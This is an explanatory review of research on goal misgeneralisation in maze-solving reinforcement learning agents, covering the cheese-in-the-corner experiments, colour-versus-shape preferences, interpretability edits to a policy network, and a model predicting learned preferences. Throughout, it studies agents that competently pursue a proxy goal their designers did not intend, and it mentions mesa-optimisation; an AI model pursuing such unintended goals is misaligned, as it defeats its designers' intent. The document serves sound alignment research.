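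Mikulik's next essay, *Utility ≠ Reward*, appeared less than a week later and used a maze as its example. An agent trains in mazes where the exit door is always red. In the test mazes the door is blue, and there are red objects elsewhere. The agent might still go to the door, it might start walking into walls, or it might reliably find a red object. A correct reward doesn't rule out the last outcome, because training uses the reward only to adjust the policy between actions, and the trained policy chooses each action without access to the reward.

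Evan Hubinger, who had worked with Mikulik on these questions, proposed studying them through experiments. Hubinger's list *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* includes training an agent where several simple goals explain the reward equally well, then testing it where those goals lead to different behaviour. Later in September 2019, Hubinger described one such experiment in more detail, using a maze as an example. A green arrow marks the end of each training maze, but in a larger test maze the arrow is somewhere other than the end. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose own maze is based on this idea, credit Hubinger with the first navigation task that has a location as its proxy goal.

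In Hubinger's illustration, however, the location was the intended goal, and an agent that followed the arrow had learned the wrong one. In the cheese maze, the agent is meant to find the cheese, so going to the corner regardless is the error. The training mazes could be identical in both cases, so which behaviour counts as the error depends only on what the designer intended.

Hubinger expected the experiment to need a network that could learn to search internally for good actions. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had introduced the term mesa-optimisation for cases where a trained model is itself an optimiser. Langosco and colleagues treat mesa-optimisation as a separate issue, because an agent without internal search can also pursue the wrong goal competently.

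Three days after Hubinger's maze proposal, Matthew Barnett suggested a maze with keys and chests, which Langosco and colleagues later built from the Procgen game Heist. Opening a chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. The agent trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

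### The mouse and the corner

In Procgen's maze game, a mouse starts in the bottom left corner of a maze of up to 25 by 25 squares and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the episode. The cheese is normally in a random place, but Langosco and colleagues changed the generator so that it was always in the top right corner. They trained an agent on these mazes the same way as in CoinRun, again without memory. When they put the cheese in random places after training, the agent ignored it and went to the top right corner.

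Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a square region in that corner, and varied the region's size from 1 by 1 to 16 by 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since going to the corner was no longer a perfect strategy in training. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) describes the same pattern with regions up to 10 by 10. A 10 by 10 region covers 16% of the largest mazes, and a 16 by 16 region covers 41%.

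*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a later study of these networks, reports that those trained with cheese in a 1 by 1 or 2 by 2 region did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 squares. Networks trained with larger regions sometimes did.

The layout of the mazes may explain this difference. In a 25 by 25 maze, the top right 5 by 5 squares include about 15 open ones, so with a region of that size the cheese is exactly in the corner in only about one level in 15. A network without memory cannot search the region systematically, because it has no record of which squares it has already visited. Training therefore favors responding to the cheese once it is close. Until then, heading for the top right is nearly always correct, so training does little to favor responding to cheese in the rest of the maze.

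### Why the corner may come first

Agents may also learn to go to the corner before they learn to go to the cheese. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, observed this order in a simplified maze. They put the cheese in the top left corner in about a third of the training episodes and in a random place in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. It then learned to go reliably to the top left area, passing through the cheese if possible. It went directly to the cheese only in the third stage. The agent learned in this order even though the cheese was usually elsewhere in the maze.

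At each transition, the agent's regret, meaning its shortfall from the best possible return, fell sharply while an estimate of the policy's complexity rose. Elliott and colleagues explain this with a theory of an idealised Bayesian learner, which shifts its belief between groups of similar policies as it sees more episodes. After n episodes, it favours the group with the lowest value of approximately:

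n × regret + λ × log n

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures complexity. Roughly, it is low if many nearby settings of the network's weights work almost as well. Suppose going to the corner has a regret 0.1 higher than going to the cheese, but a λ that is lower by 5. The learner then favours the cheese policy once 0.1 × n exceeds 5 × log n, which happens after about 280 episodes. If the regrets differ by only 0.01, as in the 5 by 5 maze with 1% distinguishing levels, it takes about 4,200 episodes. If they are equal, the learner favours the corner forever.

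The theory is about Bayesian learning, so it is only an analogy for ordinary training with gradient descent. The experiment confirms the predicted order in one small gridworld. This result also fits a guess in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, an online analysis of the network trained with a 5 by 5 region. The guess is that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and then began to learn about the cheese, and that training ended before it had lost the old behaviour.

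### Testing whether a path has a goal

Langosco and colleagues based their formal test for goal-directed behaviour on a method that Laurent Orseau, a co-author, had helped to develop in 2018. It compares two explanations of a path through a maze. On the "agent" explanation, the path is an attempt to reach some goal. On the "device" explanation, it results from fixed reactions to whatever is directly ahead. Each explanation assigns a probability to the path, averaged over all the possible goals or all the possible devices:

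P(path | agent) = sum over goals R of P(R) × P(path | R)

P(path | device) = sum over devices d of P(d) × P(path | d)

A policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns low reward in the test environment and its paths are on average more probable under the agent explanation.

Langosco and colleagues calculated both probabilities in a 20 by 20 gridworld with four possible moves. Every accessible square was equally likely in advance to be the goal. The hypothetical agent moves at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the best step towards its goal. The calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. A device also moves at random with probability ε, but otherwise follows a table that assigns a move to each type of cell it might be facing (empty, wall, start or goal).

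Suppose a path has 20 moves, each the single best step towards its final square, and there are 200 possible goals. An agent with the right goal takes this path with a probability of about 0.063, averaged over ε. Multiplying by 1/200 for the choice of goal gives about 0.0003, and the negative natural logarithm of that is about 8. If the moves were random, the figure would be 20 × log 4, or about 28. Assuming a goal adds a fixed log 200, or about 5, whereas each unexplained move adds about 1.4, so a goal is soon the better explanation for a long and winding but efficient path.

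By contrast, the single rule "if the cell ahead is empty, go right" explains a straight walk to the right, and a quarter of all possible tables contain that rule. The device figure is then only about 4, so the test would classify the walk as a device. This kind of comparison could in principle help determine whether the CoinRun agent has a goal or only a habit.

The published results cover four kinds of path. The lower of the two scores, which are negative logarithms, belongs to the more probable explanation.

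| Kind of path | Route | Agent score | Device score | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Shortest way to the goal, which is in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Shortest way to the usual place, although the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Random moves, unless the path meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
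| Robust | Shortest way to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The training path is about 3.6 million times (e^15.1) as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. The test classifies only the capability failure path as a device. Its device score of 69 is what 50 random moves would produce (50 × log 4 = 69.3), and the researchers allowed it 50 steps. They introduce the example with a fixed starting square, but the paths they scored began in random places.

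This result shows that the test can separate clear cases, but not that the trained mouse is goal-directed, because Langosco and colleagues generated the paths from simple rules that imitated each type of behaviour. They also acknowledge that sensible prior probabilities for the possible goals are generally hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger environments. The test's outcome also depends on the choice of devices. The devices here received only one cell as input, while the mouse's network receives the whole maze, and a reflex that responds to the whole maze could produce behaviour that looks much more goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard object to measures of goal-directedness because they depend on the researcher's choices in this way.

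### A mouse that often finds the cheese

Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network trained with cheese anywhere in the 5 by 5 region at the top right. They ran it in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside that region and the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route to the cheese and one to the corner. The two routes start out the same and separate at a square they call the decision square.

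The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. It sometimes went to the corner instead, and in a few mazes it reached neither. So this network does not simply ignore the cheese, unlike the agent trained with the cheese always in exactly the same place.

To find out whether the choice was predictable, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to measurements of each maze. They settled on three distances, and the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of them was larger. The table shows how often the model predicted the outcome correctly in mazes not used to fit it.

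| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese | 81.7% |

The three distances reduce the share of wrong predictions from 28.6% to 17.6%. The distance between the cheese and the corner contributes most, which is consistent with the agent having learned to look for cheese only near the corner. A plot that a co-author posted under the name monte m shows that the mouse always finds cheese inside the 5 by 5 training region, and that outside it, success depends on how far the cheese is from the corner. However, only large mazes can have cheese far from the corner, so maze size may explain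 part of this relationship.

Mini and colleagues also conclude that cheese attracts the mouse more when it is visually close. An ideal policy would consider only the number of steps to the cheese, because a mouse cannot walk through walls. But the number of steps and the straight-line distance from the decision square are closely correlated, and dropping either one lowers the model's accuracy by less than a percentage point. The researchers are more confident about the number of steps. In 13 networks trained with regions from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15, more steps always went with less cheese-seeking, whereas the straight-line distance had no effect in three of the networks and the opposite effect in one.

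### Where the network represents the cheese

Each learned filter in a convolutional network produces a grid of numbers called a channel. About halfway through this network, there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels in different mazes and found 11 with high values around the location of the cheese.

The researchers swapped activations between mazes to test whether the network uses this information, since the correlation alone doesn't show that it does. They ran the network on a second maze, copied the values of the 11 channels, and inserted them while it was processing the first. If the channels matter only because they track the cheese, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place shouldn't change the mouse's behavior, even if all the walls are different. Values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make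 the mouse behave as if the cheese were there.

In 200 mazes, inserting values from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most probable move at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the mouse largely through the cheese's location, but they also carry some other information. The mouse tended to go to the location indicated by the inserted values if it was near the corner and to ignore it if it was far away, as it does with real cheese.

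Another version of the test gave weaker results. Inserting values from a random maze into the cheese-tracking channels changed the probabilities of the moves by an average of 1.26% across every open square in 30 mazes, compared with 0.88% when the values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The location of the cheese made a difference only in the cheese-tracking channels, but Mini and colleagues concede that the effect was somewhat weaker than they would expect if those channels only tracked the cheese. The average may understate the channels' effect, because most squares are in corridors where the location of the cheese rarely affects the best move.

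### Redirecting the mouse

The researchers next set a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to a high value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the route to the top right corner. It also raised the chance of reaching more distant places, but that chance usually remained low.

To measure this, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, calculated the probability of each move on the direct route to a chosen square, and took the geometric mean. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. If every move on a ten-move route had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete the route without a mistake only 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% with a probability of 0.695. Putting real cheese on the square worked better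 than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

Researchers also tried adding and subtracting whole patterns of activations. The "cheese vector" is the network's activations for a maze with cheese minus its activations for the same maze without cheese. The "top-right vector" is the network's activations for a maze altered so that the mouse can get further into the top right corner, minus its activations for the original maze.

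| Change to the activations | Effect at decision squares |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | The mouse is much less likely to turn towards the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No effect on turning towards the cheese |
| Add the top-right vector | The mouse is more likely to turn towards the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | The mouse is no less likely to turn towards the corner |

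Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects. A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another, provided the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. The vector therefore seems to encode the cheese's position rather than the layout of the walls.

### Channels that mean "go up" or "go right"

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the last convolutional layer, a later stage of the same network. The author compared pairs of mazes that differed by only one wall, which determined whether the mouse had to go up or right to reach the cheese. The values of several channels differed strongly within these pairs, and these channels seemed to represent a direction. For example, channel 121 had high values when the way to the cheese was up, and channel 73 when it was to the right.

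These signals were reliable only under training conditions. The author examined mazes where channel 73 was highly active at the decision square. When the cheese was in the 5 by 5 training region, the path to it went right in 98% of these mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere, the path went right in only 33%, but the mouse still went right 98% of the time. In most of these mazes, the channel indicated the route to the corner. Part of the difference may arise because decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese when it is in the training region, which the author did not control for.

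The author also tested whether such a channel causes the mouse to take the wrong turn. He or she put the cheese in the bottom right corner of 1,000 mazes, where going up is seldom useful, and set channel 121 to zero. The share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese rose from 40% to 52%. It succeeded in 157 mazes where it had failed before, and failed in 35 where it had succeeded. The channel therefore influences the mouse's route, but switching it off would not help in general, because the mouse needs to go up in many other mazes.

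The author hypothesizes that many components each add support for a particular move, and that the final layers sum that support. Some components respond to the route to the cheese and others to the route to the corner, and the mouse takes whichever route gets more support. If this is correct, the network doesn't need a single part that selects between the two goals. It would also explain why the distances found by Mini and colleagues shift the odds gradually. It does not explain why a channel indicates the way to the cheese when the cheese is near the corner, but the way to the corner when the cheese is far from it.

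### Whether the network has a goal

Mikulik distinguished two ways of finding out what a trained system is trying to achieve. The behavioural approach infers a goal from the system's choices, and the internal approach looks for one in the algorithm it runs. The agent and device test is behavioural. Mini and colleagues combine the two approaches and conclude that policy networks may be best understood as pursuing several context-dependent goals.

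Their edits show that the network stores information about the cheese's location in identifiable places and uses it to choose a route. Behaviour alone could not have established this, but it isn't yet evidence of something like a desire for cheese, because any policy that reacts to cheese, even by reflex, has to detect where the cheese is. Changing channel 55 may therefore give the network a false location without changing how it responds to cheese. The results for the cheese vector favour this reading, since subtracting it usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and adding it did not make the mouse pursue the cheese more strongly.

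The top-right vector is a better candidate for a motive, because the corner attracts the mouse even when it is empty. Mini and colleagues hypothesise that the network represents how much priority to give the corner, and that adding the vector raises that priority. But subtracting the vector did not lower the priority, as it should have if the vector controlled priority in both directions.

The edits redirect the mouse mostly to places near the route to the corner. If the network had a general route-finding procedure and stored the destination separately, changing the stored destination should send the mouse anywhere in the maze. The network's ability to find its way therefore seems to depend partly on where it found cheese in training.

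A different kind of maze network comes closer to separating the two. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* analyses a network that had learned to solve 9 by 9 mazes and applies it to a 33 by 33 maze. The network fills in dead ends, which leaves the route between two given points. The paper classes it as a learned optimiser in a technical sense because it can connect any two points, but its author considers a network that can only do this too narrow in its goals to be a useful model of more capable systems.

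## Mazes with coloured shapes: which feature an agent takes as its goal

In the cheese maze, an agent could learn to seek either the goal's position or its appearance. Langosco and colleagues also tested which of two visual features, colour or shape, an agent would follow. They trained an agent in the Procgen maze game to reach a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in a random place in every level so that its position gave no clue. In the test mazes, they replaced the line with two objects, a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding cases where it could reach the gem only by crossing the red line.

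The agent therefore seemed to care more about colour than shape, although every goal in training had been both yellow and a line.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) re-examined this result with more than 1,000 agents and over 10 million test episodes. They found that "colour" was a misleading description of what most of the agents had learned.

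### Objects that vanish from the image

The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the image to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it, so a square in the largest mazes is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the image removed the line completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. When the objects remained, they covered one to four coloured pixels, which left very little shape to recognise. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

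For a rough estimate of the effect the vanishing line could have, suppose the two objects vanish independently and the agent has no preference between them. It sees both in 40% of levels, only the gem in 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%. If it goes to the visible object when it sees only one and picks at random otherwise, it reaches the gem first in 65% of levels. The artefact could therefore have inflated the apparent preference for the gem, but it probably doesn't account for all of the 89%.

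Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version of the test. Every maze had 5 by 5 squares, so the shapes stayed visible, and the objects had pure colours. The mazes had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Reaching either object ended the episode. These changes cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes, which made hundreds of runs practical.

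Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested each agent on the same 1,000 unseen levels and recorded which object it reached first and how long it took. A trained agent needed about 4 steps on average and a random one 96, so an agent with a short average was still competent, whichever object it was heading for. When one of the two objects was invisible, agents accidentally stepped on the invisible one on their way to the other about 20% of the time. The researchers therefore counted reaching an object first in 80% of levels as a full preference for it.

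Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. A few had no preference but were just as competent.

### Seeing yellow through one colour channel

When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents now preferred the line to the yellow gem, while others still chose the gem. This is odd if colour simply influences the agents more than shape does, since green is no closer to yellow than red is.

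The explanation lies in the agent's input, which consists of three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the highest value in the red and green channels and zero in the blue one. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both, and it earns the same reward in each case. On a black background, the channels it uses determine what it can detect in the test.

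| Channel the agent relies on | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem | Red line or green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Sees both | Sees only the gem | Sees only the red line |
| Green | Sees only the gem | Sees both | Sees only the green line |

An agent that relies on the green channel goes to the gem in the first test because it cannot detect the red line. In the second test, the green line looks exactly like the training line in that channel, which favours the line over the gem. An observer would conclude that the agent prefers colour in the first test and shape in the second, although it follows the same rule in both.

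If this explanation is right, agents that choose a green line over a red one should also choose the yellow gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this with 100 new agents trained on black backgrounds. Given a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. The two preferences were correlated, but one explained only 56% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.56), a weaker relationship than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well.

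The red and green lines gave such different results at first because of the game's normal backgrounds, whose textures contain more of some colours than others. This makes an object easier to see in some channels. With black backgrounds, the two lines gave much more similar results. With grey backgrounds, where every line is visible in all three channels, the difference disappeared, but many more agents lost their competence in the test.

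One result doesn't fit the explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the goal. They expected no misgeneralisation, because the agents had no choice of channel. But when the test offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents pursued the gem. The researchers don't explain why. In other tests, these agents seemed to steer around green and blue lines, perhaps because they took them for walls. A yellow line contains green, so some of the agents may have avoided it for the same reason.

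### Agents that differ only in their random seed

Within each of these experiments, the agents had the same network design, training algorithm and type of maze. They differed only in the random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the levels it trained on. The seed alone therefore determined whether an agent preferred a green line or a yellow gem.

To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is visible in all three colour channels, so an agent can detect it in more ways. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and searched the results for unusual cases.

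Only one of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another did worse than a random agent when the line was a single primary colour, but readily pursued purple lines. Two seemed to ignore the blue channel. One had no colour preference and did well in every test.

These outliers are unlikely to be due to the choice of test levels, because an error of more than a few percentage points would be rare with 1,000 levels per pair. It is much less certain how common such agents are, because a single case among 512 doesn't establish a rate and the researchers examined the data in many ways to find their outliers.

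Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, had already found that image classifiers vary similarly. They trained 15 networks with different seeds on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each network then matched a new object to one of the same shape or one of the same colour. The networks chose the shape match 62.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points across networks, even though their accuracy on ordinary photographs was nearly identical.

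Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that an explanation of one trained network's behaviour might not hold if the network is retrained with a new seed. This applies to work that concentrates on one network, such as Mini and colleagues' detailed study of a cheese-seeking mouse.

### Twelve goals and 276 pairs of objects

In May 2026, Brown and Young trained agents on many different goals, sometimes one after another, rather than training many agents on one goal. They asked whether an agent's training history predicts what it will pursue.

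The mazes were 8 by 8 cells, and each cell had a 20% chance of being a wall. The researchers discarded any maze with an open cell that the agent could not reach. Each cell was 16 by 16 pixels in the agent's view, so the shapes were small but recognisable. A goal could be a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring in black, red or blue, which makes 12 possible goals.

Twelve agents each learned one of these goals in 3 million steps of PPO training. Brown and Young then trained copies of every agent for another 3 million steps, each on one of the eight red or black goals, which produced 96 agents with two stages of training. They left out blue in the second stage because they expected it to behave like red. They trained another 190 agents in mazes that also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on reward, bringing the total to 298.

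Each test maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added green objects and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. The four colours and six shapes made 24 objects, or 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 moves.

Nothing in training required the agents' choices to be consistent with one another. An agent could have preferred a red ring to a blue cross, a blue cross to a black diamond, and a black diamond to a red ring. Brown and Young tested for consistency by giving each object an Elo score, as chess organisations do for players. If the scores of objects A and B are V_A and V_B, the predicted probability that the agent chooses A is:

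P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

An object that scores 200 points more than another should be chosen 76% of the time. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. No set of scores could have done this if the preferences were circular. One of the 512 agents appeared to have a circular preference among cyan, yellow and purple lines, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek attributed this to chance because its choices were so close to even.

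The agents had consistent preferences, but most objects scored below the option of reaching neither object, so the agents typically did not pursue them. Agents that had trained on a wider range of features pursued more objects.

Brown and Young compared features by averaging the scores of all objects with a given colour or shape. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. The cross had the strongest influence. Black had the weakest, probably because the walls were also black. Agents with a black goal relied on its shape instead.

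However, shape had an advantage only on average. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a slight preference for diamonds.

### Early goals persist and hinder later ones

Agents trained on a second goal continued to value the features of the first, even when those features had played no part in the second stage of training. One agent learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross. Afterwards it valued crosses, but it also kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds.

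Earlier training also weakened some new preferences. When an agent trained on a red diamond was then trained on a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross. On average, agents trained in two stages on goals that shared a feature showed the same pattern.

The training curves suggest why. An agent's reward often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but if the new goal shared a feature that the agent already pursued, the reward sometimes did not drop. An agent that already goes to red things can reach the red cross without using its shape, so it gets little training signal about shape.

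Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". Once an animal has learned that a light predicts food, it will learn little about a sound that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food. Brown and Young partly based their model on a 1972 theory of conditioning that explains blocking.

Blocking also means that the order of training matters. If two goals share a feature, the features found only in the first goal have an advantage over those found only in the second. Brown and Young saw strong order effects in these cases, but not when the two goals had no features in common.

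### Predicting preferences with latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's prediction method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. The ten numbers form a list, w. A second list, φ (phi), describes an object by giving a 1 to its colour and its shape and a 0 to every other feature. The value of the object to the agent is:

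v = φ · Sw

The saliency matrix S is a table of numbers that is the same for all agents. It determines how quickly the model learns to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the value of another. The model converts values into choices. If the maze contains only one object, with value v, the agent reaches it with probability p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ), so a value of 0 gives a 50% chance and a value of 4 gives a 98% chance.

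The simulated training repeatedly adjusts w so that the agent becomes more likely to reach its goal. A second term in the objective favours less predictable behaviour, which stops the value from growing forever. The weight of this term is τ (tau). In mazes without a distractor, each adjustment is proportional to:

(1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ

Here Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. Since p(1 − p) is always positive, the adjustments stop only when v reaches 1/τ, the target value. They also always point in the same direction, Sᵀφ, and this makes it possible to calculate the end point without simulating the steps:

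w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

The numerator is the gap between the target and the value the agent already gives the goal, and the denominator is the squared length of Sᵀφ. The settings of w that give the goal exactly the target value form a flat surface. Training projects w onto this surface by moving it to the nearest point. A second stage of training projects the result onto another surface.

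An example with equal feature weights shows how this produces persistence and blocking. Suppose S has no effect, every value starts at 0 and the target is 4. The agent first trains on a red cross. The gap is 4, and the squared length is 2 because the object has two features, so red and cross each gain 4/2 = 2. The agent then trains on a black cross, which already has a value of 2 because it is a cross. The gap is now only 2, so black and cross each gain 1.

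| Training | Red | Cross | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Red keeps its value of 2 throughout the second stage because the black cross used for training isn't red. Black ends up with a value of 1, half of what it would have had without the earlier training. If this agent must then choose between a red diamond and a black diamond, the model predicts that it will go to the red one 67% of the time, the black one 24% and neither 9%. Training in the opposite order reverses the preference. If the agent had trained on a blue diamond instead of the black cross, all four features would have ended with a value of 2 in either order.

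Unlike equal weights, the saliency matrix that Brown and Young estimated from their agents' choices can explain why the red cross and the red diamond led to such different preferences. With this matrix and the same starting point and target as before, training on a red cross gives cross a value of 2.7 and red 1.3. Training on a red diamond gives red 2.2 and diamond 1.8. The model therefore reproduces the reversal, but it overstates how much the agent trained on the red diamond valued diamonds.

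The target of 4 is only an illustration. Brown and Young estimated τ at 0.698, which makes the target about 1.4 and implies that an agent reaches its training goal about 81% of the time. They also used 100 small adjustments per stage instead of the exact projection, so their simulated agents may stop slightly short of the target.

### How much the training history explains

The model has 57 parameters, which all 298 agents share. Brown and Young compared it with simpler versions using a loss that measures how far the predicted frequencies of each outcome are from the observed ones, so zero would be perfect. For the second column of the table, they fitted each model only to agents with one stage of training and then used it to predict the choices of agents with two.

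| Model | Loss, all agents | Loss, two-stage agents predicted from one-stage agents | Preferred object correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of training | 0.153 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| No effect of one feature on another | 0.177 | 0.207 | 84.2% |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Treats all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

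The first stage matters, because a model that ignores it does much worse. The full model comes fairly close to the lowest loss that any model of this kind could reach. Even with a separate value for every feature in each agent, 2,980 values in all, the loss would be 0.125.

The evidence that order matters is weaker. A model given the goals an agent trained on, but not their order, does almost as well as the full model. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real but fairly small effect, and that their model may not capture it completely. Their choice of goals may also have made the effect look small. Without distractors, only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents had goals that shared exactly one feature, and order makes little difference in the other cases. The full model's advantage is larger in the second column, where it predicts the effects of a second stage absent from its training data.

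A more serious problem, given Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results, is that Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so some of the differences between agents may be due to chance. The comparison between the red cross and the red diamond, for example, involves one agent of each kind. Brown and Young argue that their many combinations of goals serve a similar purpose to repeated runs. This is reasonable for averages across dozens of agents but doesn't help with individual cases. Some of the averages also include few agents. Among those with a single stage of training and no distractor, only three learned to reach a cross and four learned to reach something red.

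All the agents also had the same convolutional network design and were trained with the same algorithm in the same kind of maze. The model assumes the value of an object is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, so it could not represent an agent that likes red crosses but not other red objects or other crosses. Brown and Young tried a version that allowed such combinations, but it predicted the agents' choices less well. That version also left out the effects of one feature on another, so the comparison doesn't settle whether combinations matter.

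### Why colour won in 2022 and shape in 2026

Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the inductive bias of convolutional networks, citing Ritter and colleagues and Feinman and Lake's *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018). But neither study shows that such networks favour shape regardless of their training data. Feinman and Lake trained their networks on labels that depended only on shape. Before training, their convolutional network matched objects by colour slightly more often than by shape (42% compared with 38%). When they used labels that depended on colour, the networks developed a colour bias instead, and needed less data to do so.

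*Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) tested networks on photographic negatives, which keep an object's shape but change its colours. Networks with similar accuracy on normal images performed very differently on the negatives. The researchers concluded that convolutional networks have no intrinsic shape bias.

*Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017) offers the closest comparison to the maze agents. Its agent also learned by reinforcement and had a convolutional network for vision. It saw a one-word instruction and two objects in a simulated room, and earned a reward for bumping into the right object. In training, the invented word "dax" might always refer to a black pencil. In the test, the agent then had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. An agent that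 had learned eight shape words and eight colour words favoured the object with the matching colour, while one that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words favoured the object with the matching shape.

Hill and colleagues suggest that colour has an advantage in balanced training because it is directly available in the pixels, whereas the network has to compute shape from them. They attribute the shape bias of ImageNet networks to the photographs' labels, which distinguish far more categories by shape than by colour.

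Experiments on image classifiers also suggest that colour is an easier feature than shape. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on images where colour and shape predicted the label equally well. The trained networks represented colour much more clearly than shape, and colour was already easier to read from the untrained networks. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, found that networks favour simple cues such as colour when several cues work equally well. Their explanation is that more weight settings produce a solution based on a simple cue, which is similar to the guess about why the CoinRun agent learned to move right.

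On this evidence, the colour preference reported in 2022 is unsurprising, but the shape preference reported in 2026 needs more explanation. Several differences between the experiments could have contributed to it.

One possible explanation is the size of the objects. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a feature predicts the right answer from how easily a network can extract it, which they call its availability. They gave a network images with a circle and a square, where the colour of each predicted the label. The network relied more on the larger object, sometimes even when the smaller one predicted the label better. A shape made of one to four pixels is barely available, whereas Brown and Young's objects each had a cell of 16 by 16 pixels. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because most agents in Ramanauskas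 and Şimşek's simplified mazes still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, even though each square was about 13 pixels wide.

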